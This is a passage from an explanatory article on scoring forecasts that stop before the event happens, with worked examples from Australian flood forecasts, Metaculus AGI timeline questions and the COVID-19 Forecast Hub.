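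Modellers can also let the program run to 2200, but they then need assumptions about computing power, research spending and the number of researchers for another 150 years. Davidson's 10,000-year figures show how much such assumptions can matter. When modellers have no good basis for them, it is better to report the upper end of the range as "after 2050".

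## Seven-day flood forecasts: how to score a distribution that stops

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's river simulations run for seven days and, like the AI models that stop in 2050, often end before the event being forecast has happened. But the Bureau learns within a week how each forecast turned out. Taggart and colleagues used two of its forecasting systems for the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment to test ways of scoring a distribution with a cutoff.

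Each forecast is an ensemble, a set of simulations with different rainfall. A hydrological model turns the rainfall into hourly river heights, and forecasters note when the river first passes a given flood level in each simulation. F(s) is the share of simulations in which the river has passed that level by hour s.

Suppose an ensemble has four simulations. The river passes the minor flood level after 48, 72 and 120 hours in three of them, and stays below it throughout the fourth. F rises to 25%, 50% and 75% at those hours and stays at 75% until the forecast ends at 168 hours. The remaining 25% is the tail mass, the probability that the river passes that level later or never does.

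### Treating the forecast and the outcome alike

If a week passes without a flood, the Bureau knows only that a flood will come later or never. To match this, Taggart and colleagues combine all the forecast's probability after 168 hours into a single "later or never" outcome, then apply an ordinary proper scoring rule.

This works because a forecaster who believes F also believes the Bureau's record will follow F with the probabilities after the cutoff added together. A proper rule gives her the best expected score for reporting that belief, so she can't gain by changing any probability before the cutoff or by misstating the total after it. Two forecasts that differ only in how they spread probability after the cutoff are identical once those probabilities are added together, so they always get the same score. Statisticians call such a rule locally proper.

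*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. It holds for any region of interest, not just the time before a cutoff, and for any strictly proper rule, meaning one under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

In their example, Jim draws a ball from a vase and wins a car if it is silver. The vase holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls. Jim thinks it holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam has the better expected log score over all three colours because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim cares only about winning, and he correctly puts the probability of silver at one in six, while Pam puts it at one in three. Combining orange and blue into "not silver" gives Jim the better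 expected score. Renormalising would not distinguish their forecasts, since both would give silver 100%.

### Two scores with a cutoff

Applied to the log score, this method gives the censored log score. If f is the forecast's density and c is the cutoff, the penalty is

−ln f(t) if the event happens at time t, before c,

−ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened by c.

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) proposed this score in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* for judging forecasts over one range of outcomes, such as large financial losses.

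The corresponding version of CRPS adds up the squared gap between curve and step only until the cutoff:

CRPS_c(F, t) = ∫₀ᶜ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds.

This score is a special case of the threshold-weighted CRPS in Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. The threshold-weighted CRPS lets an evaluator weight some parts of the range more than others. For the flood forecasts, the weight is one before 168 hours and zero afterwards.

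If the river in the four-simulation example floods after 96 hours, the gap is zero for the first 48 hours, 25% for the next 24, 50% for the next 48, and 25% for the last 48. The score is 24 × 0.0625 + 48 × 0.25 + 48 × 0.0625, or 16.5 hours. If the river doesn't flood within the week, the gap is F and the score is 40.5 hours. We can calculate both scores without knowing when the fourth simulated river would have flooded.

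The formula also shows why honest forecasts have the best expected score. At any hour s, the squared gap is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the river will have flooded by then, and a forecaster minimises its expected value by giving her true probability. The integral includes this score for every moment up to the cutoff and none after it. Her probabilities just before the cutoff determine the tail mass.

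For the censored log score, we can split the penalty for an event before the cutoff into two parts:

−ln f(t) = −ln(f(t)/F(c)) − ln F(c).

The first part is the log score of the renormalised forecast, and the second is a yes-or-no score for the probability that the event happens before the cutoff. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* adds the two to get the censored log score.

Forecaster A, who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050, and the sceptic, who gives it 5%, have identical renormalised forecasts. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, both get a penalty of 0.92 for timing. For the yes-or-no question of whether AGI arrives by 2050, A gets another 0.69 and the sceptic another 3.00. If 2050 ends without AGI, only the yes-or-no penalty applies, which is 0.69 for A and 0.05 for the sceptic.

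Both scores are locally proper, but they penalise errors about the tail mass very differently. Suppose the fourth simulated river floods after 167 hours instead of staying below the flood level. The forecast probability of a flood within the week is now 100%. If no flood comes, the threshold-weighted CRPS rises only from 40.5 to 40.9 hours, because the change makes the forecast worse for just one hour. The log score for whether a flood comes within the week rises from 1.39 to infinity. Anyone who cares about the tail mass should therefore report a separate score for that yes-or-no question beside the threshold-weighted CRPS.

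The Bureau has a practical reason to prefer the threshold-weighted CRPS, which can use an ensemble's list of times as it is. The log score needs a density, so someone would have to smooth the list first.

### Why scoring only the events that happened goes wrong

Scoring only the forecasts for which a flood came, because only those have a known flood time, rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of a flood. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood this week, split equally between the first and second halves. If she reports 5% for each half, she gets a log penalty of 3.00 when a flood comes. If she claims 50% for each half, the penalty is only 0.69. She would then be forecasting a certain flood every week, with no penalty for the nine weeks in ten without one.

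Economists had the same problem with an earlier score for financial forecasts, which counted the log score only when the outcome fell in the region of interest. Diks and colleagues found that this score favours forecasts that put more probability in that region. Gneiting and Ranjan likewise say that forecasters can hedge against the test based on it.

Taggart and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 products, each of which fails after three stages. The stages last three months, two months and one month on average, so the average product fails after six months. Five invented forecasters predict when each product will fail:

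- Lucy knows only the overall distribution of failure times.
- Muli also knows how long the first stage lasted.
- Hannah knows how long the first two stages lasted together, and has the right distribution for the third.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows but thinks the third stage lasts half a month on average.
- Omar also knows what Hannah knows but thinks the third stage lasts three months on average.

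Lucy, Muli and Hannah all make the best possible use of what they know. A sound score should therefore put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. The table gives their average penalties, where lower is better.

| Score | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all failure times known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| CRPS, only failures within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
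| Threshold-weighted CRPS, cutoff 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, cutoff 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Censored log score, cutoff 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Censored log score, cutoff 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

About 21% of the products fail within four months. Scoring only those puts Penny (0.237) ahead of Hannah (0.315), although Penny's forecasts are systematically too early. With the threshold-weighted CRPS and a cutoff of six months, Hannah (0.232) is ahead of Penny (0.275) again. This is due to the change of score, not the later cutoff, because the threshold-weighted CRPS is locally proper at four months too.

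Penny wins under the faulty method because her mistake resembles renormalising. For a product that enters its third stage after exactly three months, Hannah gives a 39% chance of failure by 3.5 months and a 63% chance by four months. But the method counts this product only if it fails by four months, and among products that do, 62% have failed by 3.5 months. Penny gives 63% for 3.5 months, which is almost the same as the renormalised figure. Hannah could match her by renormalising, but she would then be reporting a probability she doesn't believe.

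The survival-CRPS, from medical statistics, is a subtler way to handle missing event times, but it also fails. It uses the full CRPS when the event happens before the cutoff, and otherwise it counts only the gap up to the cutoff. With a cutoff of two months, this again puts Penny (0.005) ahead of Hannah (0.007).

The error comes from scoring dates after the cutoff. If a product fails early, the score penalizes any remaining doubt at later dates, but if it doesn't fail early, nothing offsets that penalty. Forecasters therefore score best by being honest up to the cutoff and claiming that failure is certain immediately afterwards. Penny's curve reaches 100% sooner than Hannah's, which gives Penny an advantage.

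Discarding cases also loses information. In the flood data, more than 81% of the forecast times had no minor flood within the horizon, and each of those cases helps test whether the forecaster gave too much probability to a flood. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, notes that the renormalised score is undefined when a forecast gives the region no probability, as happens when none of its simulations produces a flood.

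De Punder and colleagues describe the loss of information using hypothesis tests. Suppose one of two forecasts is exactly right up to the cutoff and we want to find out which. Among all tests with the same chance of wrongly choosing the second forecast, the one based on the difference between the forecasts' censored log scores is the most likely to choose it when it is right. The test based on renormalised forecasts lacks this guarantee. In practice both forecasts are usually wrong somewhere, and then there is generally no single best test.

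### Medians can be scored, means cannot

Forecasters often publish a summary instead of a whole curve. A warning that major flooding is "likely 6 to 9 hours from now" is easier to use than a graph of F. To score a summary fairly, we need a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting its true value.

Even without a cutoff, the scoring rule has to match the statistic that forecasters report. When Taggart and colleagues scored the five forecasters' mean failure times by absolute error, Penny (0.706) beat Hannah (0.729). But absolute error is the matching rule for medians, and when the forecasters reported medians instead, Hannah (0.686) beat Penny (0.754). Squared error, the matching rule for means, also put Hannah first.

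With a cutoff, medians and other quantiles can still be scored. The usual rule is quantile loss. For level α, such as 0.9 for the date by which the forecaster sees a 90% chance, a forecast x and an outcome t give a penalty of

α × (t − x) if the event comes after x,

(1 − α) × (x − t) if it comes at or before x.

Taggart and colleagues keep this formula but replace any time after the cutoff, in the forecast or the outcome, with the cutoff. If someone gives 72 hours as the median flood time and the flood comes at 96 hours, the penalty is 0.5 × (96 − 72), or 12 hours. If no flood comes within the week, the penalty is 0.5 × (168 − 72), or 48 hours. A forecaster whose median is beyond the cutoff only has to say "after 168 hours".

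This works because moving all later times back to the cutoff keeps the times in order. The median therefore stays the same unless it was after the cutoff, in which case it becomes the cutoff.

A mean also depends on how long after the cutoff the late floods are expected. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a flood after 24 hours and a 20% chance of one after 200 hours. Another gives the same 80% but puts the other 20% at 600 hours. Their means are about 59 and 139 hours, both within the week. Yet the two forecasters have identical beliefs about everything the Bureau can record by hour 168. Any rule that gave the first forecaster the best expected score for reporting 59 would therefore do the same for the second, so no rule can reward both for reporting their true means. The medians don't have this problem, because both are 24 hours.

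The restricted mean from the discussion of the LEAP survey avoids this difficulty because it averages the earlier of the event time and the cutoff. It is about 53 hours for both forecasters. Squared error can score it because the Bureau observes that earlier time in every case. The single most likely date has no proper scoring method, even when every event time is known.

An interval can be scored if its ends are quantiles. The interquartile interval runs from the 25% date to the 75% date, and its penalty is the sum of the two quantile losses. At six months, this penalty is 0.262 for Hannah, 0.309 for Penny and 0.413 for Omar.

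Taggart and colleagues also tried interval scores on wind forecasts for Botany Bay in Sydney. People in small boats need to know when the wind will first exceed 15 knots, and windsurfers want at least that much wind. The forecast covers an 18-hour period each day. They used 2023 data to correct the wind forecasts and turn each predicted time into an interquartile interval, then scored the results on 2024 data. A prediction of 8 hours, for instance, became an interval from about 5.9 to 7.7 hours.

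When the corrected forecast never reached 15 knots, they entered 1,000 hours as a placeholder. Any other number above 18 would have given the same score. The average penalty fell from 6.02 to 2.66 hours. Part of that improvement probably came from giving an interval at all, since the original forecast was a single time, which they scored as an interval of zero width.

A cutoff can leave too little information to compare quantiles that usually fall after it. In the product simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates were both after six months in about 97% of cases. With a six-month cutoff, their average penalties were so close that 10,000 products weren't enough to separate them reliably, and Muli came out significantly ahead only when the simulation was repeated with 500,000. For a forecast that stops early, scoring a 10% date is often more informative than scoring a 90% date.

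### How the cutoff can change the ranking

Hannah ranks first at every cutoff because she uses the most information and uses it correctly. The order of imperfect forecasters can change with the cutoff. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, Omar (0.380) beats Muli (0.440) at six months, but Muli (0.920) beats Omar (0.943) at twelve months.

Scoring the yes-or-no question for each date separately shows why. Omar does better for dates up to about 6.5 months, and Muli does better after about 7. Early on, Omar often knows that a product hasn't reached its third stage and so can't have failed, whereas Muli knows only about the first stage. Later, most products have reached the third stage, and Omar scores worse because he expects that stage to last three times as long as it does. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up these yes-or-no scores up to the cutoff, so a later cutoff includes more of the dates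 for which Muli does better.

Neither ranking is wrong. Someone pricing a six-month guarantee should prefer Omar's forecasts, and someone with decisions to make eight or ten months out should prefer Muli's. As Allen explains, every proper score ranks the true distribution best on average, but different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

The ranking also depends on the choice of score. At twelve months, Omar is well ahead of Muli on the censored log score (1.397 against 1.827) but behind on the threshold-weighted CRPS. An evaluator who tried several cutoffs and scores could therefore often find a combination that favoured a particular forecaster. It is safer to choose both before seeing the results, and to publish the yes-or-no scores for each date so that readers can find the dates that matter to them.

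### The two flood systems

The Bureau's system A has 12 simulations, each with rainfall from a different weather model. System B has 32, which use randomly generated rainfall for the first part of the forecast and rainfall from weather models after that. Both systems use the same hydrological model. Taggart and colleagues compared them at eight locations and 665 forecast times between May 2024 and July 2025. The Bureau issued forecasts every three hours when there was a flood risk and once a day otherwise, so risky periods are overrepresented.

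Even so, more than 81% of the forecast times had no minor flood within the horizon. In more than 87% of cases, at least one of system A's simulated rivers never reached the minor flood level, so the system's forecast curve stayed below 100%. Almost all the evidence therefore involves a cutoff in the outcome, the forecast or both.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is easy to compute from an ensemble. After changing every time beyond 168 hours to 168, we take the average distance between the simulated times and the actual time, then subtract half the average distance between pairs of simulated times. For the four-simulation example with a flood after 96 hours, this gives 42 − 25.5, or 16.5 hours, as before. Taggart and colleagues also corrected for ensemble size, because a small ensemble otherwise gets a worse score just for being small. These were the averages:

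| Flood level | System A (hours) | System B (hours) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.291 | 3.736 | 0.031 |
| Moderate | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.020 |
| Major | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

For minor floods, system A's penalty was about 12% lower. The 3.291-hour average includes the many weeks without a flood, when a forecast that gave a flood little chance had a penalty close to zero, so it doesn't mean that the system missed floods by about three hours on average.

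The evidence for system A is moderate. Taggart and colleagues averaged the scores over the eight locations, because a flood at one often means a flood at the next, and their test allowed for similarity between successive forecasts. But they tested only whether A was better than B. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the p-value for minor floods to about 0.06. When they scored interquartile intervals for minor floods instead of whole curves, A was ahead with a score of 3.771 hours to B's 4.014, but the p-value was 0.171. Many of the forecasts also concern the same few floods, because the data cover only one river system over 15 months.

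The result for major floods has the smallest p-value but is probably the least useful. An average penalty of 0.001 hours, less than four seconds, suggests that both systems nearly always gave a major flood almost no chance, and were right. If so, the comparison depends mostly on which system raised fewer false alarms, and is weak evidence of how well either would predict the timing of a major flood.

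### Events that may never happen

Few people would say a river will never flood, but for some other events "never" is a serious possibility. Taggart and colleagues extend their method to such events by treating "never" as an infinite time. The later-or-never outcome already includes "never", so neither score needs a new formula. The cutoff also keeps CRPS finite, since a flood forecaster who gives "never" a 20% chance can't get a penalty above 168 hours.

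The disadvantage is that forecasters get no credit for being right about what happens after the cutoff. Someone who is sure of a flood on the eighth day gets the same score as someone who is sure that the river will never flood. An eight-day horizon would separate them if both had stated probabilities for the eighth day, but no horizon would be long enough to confirm that the river will never flood.

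The Bureau also has the advantage that every forecast stops at 168 hours. In medical trials, patients leave at different times, and if a patient dies after two years, nobody knows how much longer they would otherwise have stayed in the trial. Jonkers and colleagues deal with this by averaging the score over all the cutoffs the patient might have had, weighting each cutoff by how likely it was.

The weights have to come from data on when patients leave, not from the forecast under evaluation. In the paper's experiments, scores with weights taken from the forecast sometimes ranked another forecast above the true distribution. The method also assumes that, among patients with the same known characteristics, when they leave is unrelated to when they die. If patients tend to leave when their health is failing, the scores can be misleading even if evaluators choose the weights carefully.

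## Metaculus date questions: scoring before AGI arrives and beyond the range

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has questions about when AGI will arrive that may stay open until about 2200, beyond the lifetimes of everyone who has answered them so far. The platform needs a rule for scoring forecasts if AGI arrives after a question's date range ends or never arrives. It also needs a fair way to score forecasts during the decades within the range when AGI hasn't yet arrived.

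### A range with an open end

Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced that the edges of a question's range could now be "open", letting forecasters put some probability "outside the range". Its example was a question on supersonic transport with a range ending in 2030. Any later date would earn the same points, so forecasters could think of dates beyond the range as "never", making this a single later-or-never outcome.

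At first, forecasters couldn't set that probability directly. They placed a logistic curve, which resembles a bell curve with thicker tails, and the software calculated how much of it lay beyond the range. Such a curve could have closely matched the forecast of forecaster A, who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. If centred on the end of 2050, it can give 12%, 27% and 50% for those years.

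A single symmetrical hump would not have suited someone who expected AGI soon or not at all. To put 50% of the probability after the cutoff, a forecaster had to centre the hump on the cutoff, which also made it the most likely date. Tim Dettmers, who expected AGI around 2036 or never, could not have expressed that view with one hump. Metaculus said that a later update would probably allow curves with several peaks, which would give forecasters almost full control of the probability outside the range.

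### From a forecast to points

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the present rules. The platform uses the log score but reverses the sign, so that higher is better, and compares each forecast with a "chance" forecast. For a date inside the range, the result is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln f(t) − ln b) / 2.

Here f(t) is the density that the forecaster gave to the actual date, and b is the density of the chance forecast. Both are measured with the whole range scaled to length one. If both ends of the range are closed, the chance forecast is flat and b is 1. If one end is open, the chance forecast has 5% of its probability beyond that end and the other 95% spread evenly over the range, so b is 0.95. If both ends are open, b is 0.9.

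The FAQ has no separate formula for an outcome beyond the range. The 5% suggests the obvious counterpart, which replaces f(t) with the probability P that the forecaster put beyond the open end:

100 × (ln P − ln 0.05) / 2.

Metaculus also adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which amounts to one percentage point of probability spread over the whole range. This makes the worst possible score −230, where a forecaster who put zero density on the actual date would otherwise score minus infinity. The platform caps the peak of each curve at a density of about 35, so the best possible score is +183. Both limits were still in a September 2025 version of the FAQ.

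Suppose a question about AGI has a range from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, with an open upper end. B gives 30%, 60% and 80% for the same years as A, and both spread their probabilities evenly within each period. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, A scores −33 and B scores −13. Both do worse than chance because A gave that decade 20% and B gave it 30%, while the chance forecast gives it about 40%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, the formula above gives A +115 and B +69. B gets a large positive score despite thinking AGI by 2050 was 80% likely, because his 20% for "later or never" is four times the chance forecast's 5%.

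A Baseline score can therefore be misleading on its own. But the same baseline applies to everyone who answered the question, so it doesn't affect who did better. The plain log score is enough to compare A and B.

### The two AGI questions

The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has a range from March 2020 to January 2200, with both ends open. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

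Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car, and score highly on questions from many academic subjects and on programming problems. The question's range ends in December 2199, but forecasters can also put probability on later dates. Both questions ask when somebody will have devised, tested and publicly announced a qualifying system.

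In October 2026, the Metaculus community's median for the weakly general system was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. For the general system, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and about 1,900 on the second. Four months earlier, both medians were later, at June 2028 and February 2033.

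The range for the weakly general system begins on 23 September 2026, so the community put a quarter of its probability on earlier dates, even though the question was still open in October. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system already meets the terms and that Metaculus will eventually resolve the question to a past date. Others may not have updated their forecasts. A forecast stands until its author changes it, although the community median gives recent forecasts more weight.

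If we treat those past dates as ruled out, we divide the remaining probability by 75%, just as A would update if 2030 ended without AGI. The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 62.5%. That is around October 2028, about 13 months later than the published figure, if the probability is spread evenly between the old median and the old 75% date.

The Metaculus community puts very little probability on dates beyond the range. In 2025, it gave 1.5% to a weakly general system arriving after 2200 and 1.7% to a general system arriving after 2199. The LEAP experts left 20% for AGI arriving in 2100 or later, or never. Part of the difference is due to LEAP's cutoff being about a century earlier and its definition of AGI being more demanding. But forecasters also have little reason to think hard about whether the Metaculus tail should be 1.5% or 15%, because nobody alive today will receive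 a score for it.

### Scoring A and B

The table gives A's and B's log scores for each of the four outcomes, as penalties, so lower is better. The last two columns give the scores after renormalising the forecasts.

| Outcome | A | B | A renormalised | B renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 0.98 |
| AGI in 2031–2040 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AGI in 2041–2050 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
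| Later or never | 0.69 | 1.61 | no score | no score |

If AGI arrives in the 2030s, B scores better than A. Renormalising reverses the order by raising A's 20% to 40% and B's 30% to 37.5%.

The renormalised scores leave out the penalty on whether AGI arrives by 2050, which is 0.69 for A and 0.22 for B. A does better on timing, but that advantage is small compared with what B gains by giving arrival by 2050 a higher probability.

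The renormalised forecasts have no finite score for the last row, because each gives AGI by 2050 a probability of 100%. An evaluator would have to either give both an infinite penalty or leave the case out. Leaving it out would hide A's best result, which comes from the outcome she thought most likely.

### Scores before the question resolves

We can compare A and B before 2050. A gave a 70% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2040, and B gave 40%. If it hasn't arrived by then, A's penalty so far is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and B's is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Someone who had trusted them equally should then favour A by 7 to 4.

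When Metaculus introduced open-ended ranges, date questions had no "points along the way" of this kind. In an online discussion about resolving long-range forecasts, one participant suggested a way to add them. The probability that AGI arrives in a particular period t after some date s can be split into two factors:

P(T = t) = P(T > s) × P(T = t | T > s).

The first factor is the probability that AGI has not arrived by s. The second is the probability that it then arrives in period t. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the final penalty is the penalty at s plus a penalty for whatever happens next. For A and B, with s at the end of 2040, this gives:

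| What happens after 2040 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2041–2050 | 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.61 | 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61 |
| Later or never | 0.36 + 0.34 = 0.69 | 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61 |

(The second line for A doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) With these four outcomes, B can tie with A if AGI arrives in the 2040s, but he can't beat her. He could beat her if they had given probabilities for single years and he had put most of his 20% for the 2040s on the right year.

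The second penalty can't be negative, because no probability is greater than one. The interim penalty is therefore a lower bound on the final one. In 2040 we already know that B's final penalty will be at least 0.92.

This bound holds for the probabilities of periods but not for densities, which can be greater than one. Suppose B had put 18 of his 20 percentage points for the 2040s on a single month, March 2045, and AGI arrived in that month. If we score the month as a period, his penalty is −ln 0.18, or 1.71, which is above the minimum of 0.92. If we use his density per year instead, it is 0.18 × 12, or 2.16, and the penalty is −0.77, which is below the minimum. If we use his density per day, the penalty is about 5.15. The forecast and outcome are the same each time, so whether the bound holds for a density depends on the unit of time.

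The bound fails for Metaculus's own date scores for this reason. A density of 35, the highest the platform allows, gives a penalty of −3.56. Interim scores do limit the final ones if the final scores use the probabilities of fixed periods, such as months or years. The interim score is the same either way, and it is a proper score for the yes-or-no question of whether AGI will have arrived by 2040.

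Interim scores have a more serious weakness when there is only one event to forecast. Until AGI arrives, the leader is always whoever thought it least likely. The sceptic who gave AGI a 3% chance by 2040 has an interim penalty of 0.03, far ahead of A, and someone certain that AGI would never come has a penalty of zero. If AGI then arrives in the 2040s, the sceptic's penalty rises to 3.91, because he gave that decade 2%, and the other person's becomes infinite. A ranking published in 2040 would be correct about the evidence so far, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of skill.

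### When arrival ends the question early

A yes-or-no question about whether AGI will arrive by 2050 can resolve as yes on any day but as no only at the end. Many platforms let people change their forecasts while a question is open, and the platforms then average each person's scores over time. If the average covers only the time until the question resolves, forecasters can gain by overstating the chance of an early yes.

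Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for the rule used by Good Judgment Open and several related platforms, which average the Brier score in this way. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question resolves as no after a year. Call the forecast for the first two weeks p. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Once the two weeks have passed, the forecaster can safely say 0%, so the expected penalty is

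0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This is lowest when p is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report 74%.

The distortion grows as the early period becomes a smaller share of the time the question is open. Sempere and Lawsen also consider a two-year question with a 1% chance of the event happening on the first day, and say that the best report is 99.86%. Their formula actually gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

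Sempere and Lawsen show that a question on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office had suspiciously high probabilities at the start. One question is weak evidence, and they don't think the forecasters were exploiting the rule on purpose. But the company behind the platform told them it had pointed out the problem during a forecasting programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and that other participants had voted not to correct it.

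The remedy is to fix the weight of each day in advance. If a question was scheduled to run for a year and resolves after two weeks, those two weeks count for 2/52 of the score whether the answer was yes or no. Both terms in the formula then have the same weight, so the best report is 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen note that Metaculus already sets the score to zero for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, and includes those zeros in the average. The Metaculus FAQ explains why, using a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can only resolve early as yes, so without the zeros a forecaster could gain an advantage by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later.

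The FAQ also gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if not, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest employee reports 24% for the first week and 5% after that. Without the zeros, this honest forecast earns an average of +36 points, while reporting 99% in the first week earns +68. With the zeros, the honest forecast earns +56 and the exaggerated one earns +48.

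The zeros shrink scores on the AGI questions. The question about a weakly general system opened in January 2020 and is due to close in January 2200. If such a system appeared at the end of 2034, the question would have been open for about 15 of its 180 years, so only about 8% of the average would come from actual forecasts. Someone who had kept a score of +60 throughout would finish with +5. The FAQ has an entry on why users can get a small score when they were right.

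### Forecasters who won't wait until 2200

Fixing the weights doesn't help with forecasters who care only about points they will live to receive. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top forecaster on another platform who was answering a question about a possible US antitrust case. He expected a lot of points if the government sued, and said he probably wouldn't care about his score by the time the question could resolve as no.

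A would have the same incentive on a question that runs to 2200 if she cared only about points she receives by the end of 2050. She will get some by then only if AGI has arrived, so she can move her 50% for later dates into the years before 2050 without losing any points she cares about. Her best report is 20%, 40% and 40% for the three periods and nothing afterwards. Those are her renormalised figures, so anyone who took them at face value would think she was certain of AGI by 2050. The log score is proper, but it protects against this only if the forecaster values a point in 2200 as much as a point in 2035.

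Metaculus considered awarding points for date questions only on the scheduled end date, even if the event happened early, which would treat early and late outcomes alike. This would work for a question that ends in 2030, but on the AGI questions nobody would receive points for more than 170 years.

A shorter range with an open end seems a better answer. If the range ended in 2050, A would get a score that year whether or not AGI had arrived, and her 50% for "later or never" would count. The announcement made a similar point, expressing hope that open ends would make shorter-term questions easier to write. Metaculus could keep the range to 2200, so that people can still see the whole curve, and add a separate score at the end of each decade.

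### Questions with different evaluation dates

A platform that scored its date questions this way would soon have many with different cutoffs, such as 2030, 2040 or 2050. This causes no difficulty if the evaluator knows every question's cutoff. Jonkers and colleagues point out that each forecast can then be scored up to its own cutoff, without the averaging over possible cutoffs that is often necessary in medical trials.

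If AGI arrives in 2035, we may never learn how long Metaculus would have kept the question open. This doesn't affect the log score, because the penalty for an observed arrival depends only on the forecast's density at that date. But CRPS also includes the gap between the forecast and certainty from 2035 until the unknown cutoff. Averaging over the possible cutoffs gives later dates less weight. For example, if a question still open in 2035 had an even chance of being open in 2045, the gap in 2045 gets half weight.

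An evaluator could also use the forecast itself to fill in the missing outcome. Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, and the evaluator wants to give A a final score at that point. She has 70% of her probability left, with 20 points for the 2040s and 50 for later or never. If the evaluator assumes her forecast is right, the first outcome has a 2/7 chance and the second a 5/7 chance, so her expected penalty is 2/7 × 1.61 + 5/7 × 0.69, or 0.95.

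But if A had put all 70 points on "later or never", the same method would have given her a penalty of only 0.36. She would have lowered her penalty by 0.59 by claiming that AGI couldn't arrive in the 2040s, although nothing about the 2040s had been observed. The method penalises any uncertainty about the future because it uses the forecaster's own probabilities as both the prediction and the answer. The interim score avoids this, since it is 0.36 however she divides the 70 points.

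Jonkers and colleagues tested five published scores that use the forecast to make up for missing outcomes. In each of four simulated settings, they compared the true distribution with four false ones. Of the 20 resulting rankings, 9 did not put the true distribution first. In one setting, the false forecasts were designed to exploit such scores, and three of the five scores ranked the true distribution last. The scores that Jonkers and colleagues recommend put it first every time. These scores' rankings were also largely stable when the probabilities of the various cutoffs had to be estimated.

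Medical trials assume that the cutoff is unrelated to the event, but this assumption would be easy to violate with AGI. If journalists tend to review old forecasts after a disappointing year for AI, their comparisons will favour the sceptics, and if they do so after a breakthrough, they will favour people like B. A platform can avoid the problem by announcing the evaluation dates when each question opens.

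## The COVID-19 Forecast Hub: forecasters who cover different ranges

Forecasters may cover different ranges even when the evaluation dates are announced in advance. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had this problem every week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts of COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths. It stopped accepting forecasts in May 2024.

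Teams chose which places to cover and how far ahead to forecast. They could forecast weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead, but many stopped at four (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). They also missed weeks. *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness* (Bracher, 2020) tabulates how many places models covered in each of 15 weeks from May to August 2020. GT-DeepCOVID covered 25 places when it joined and 48 by the end. IHME-CurveFit usually covered about 50 but skipped three weeks.

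The teams' average scores were therefore not comparable. A team could improve its average by including small territories where weekly deaths were easy to forecast because they were nearly always zero (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). Forecasting further ahead worsened the average, since four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts.

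### Comparing two teams where they overlap

The hub collected each forecast of deaths as 23 quantiles and scored it with the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) defines. Suppose a team gives a 50% chance that deaths will be between 40 and 60, and 30 people die. The penalty is the interval's width, 20, plus 4 for each of the 10 deaths by which it missed, for a total of 60. The weighted interval score combines the penalties for intervals at several levels with the error of the median. The score is proper and approximates CRPS.

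Johannes Bracher, a statistician who worked with the hub, proposed comparing teams in pairs. In this invented example, Red and Blue are teams, and the baseline is a simple model that projects last week's deaths forward.

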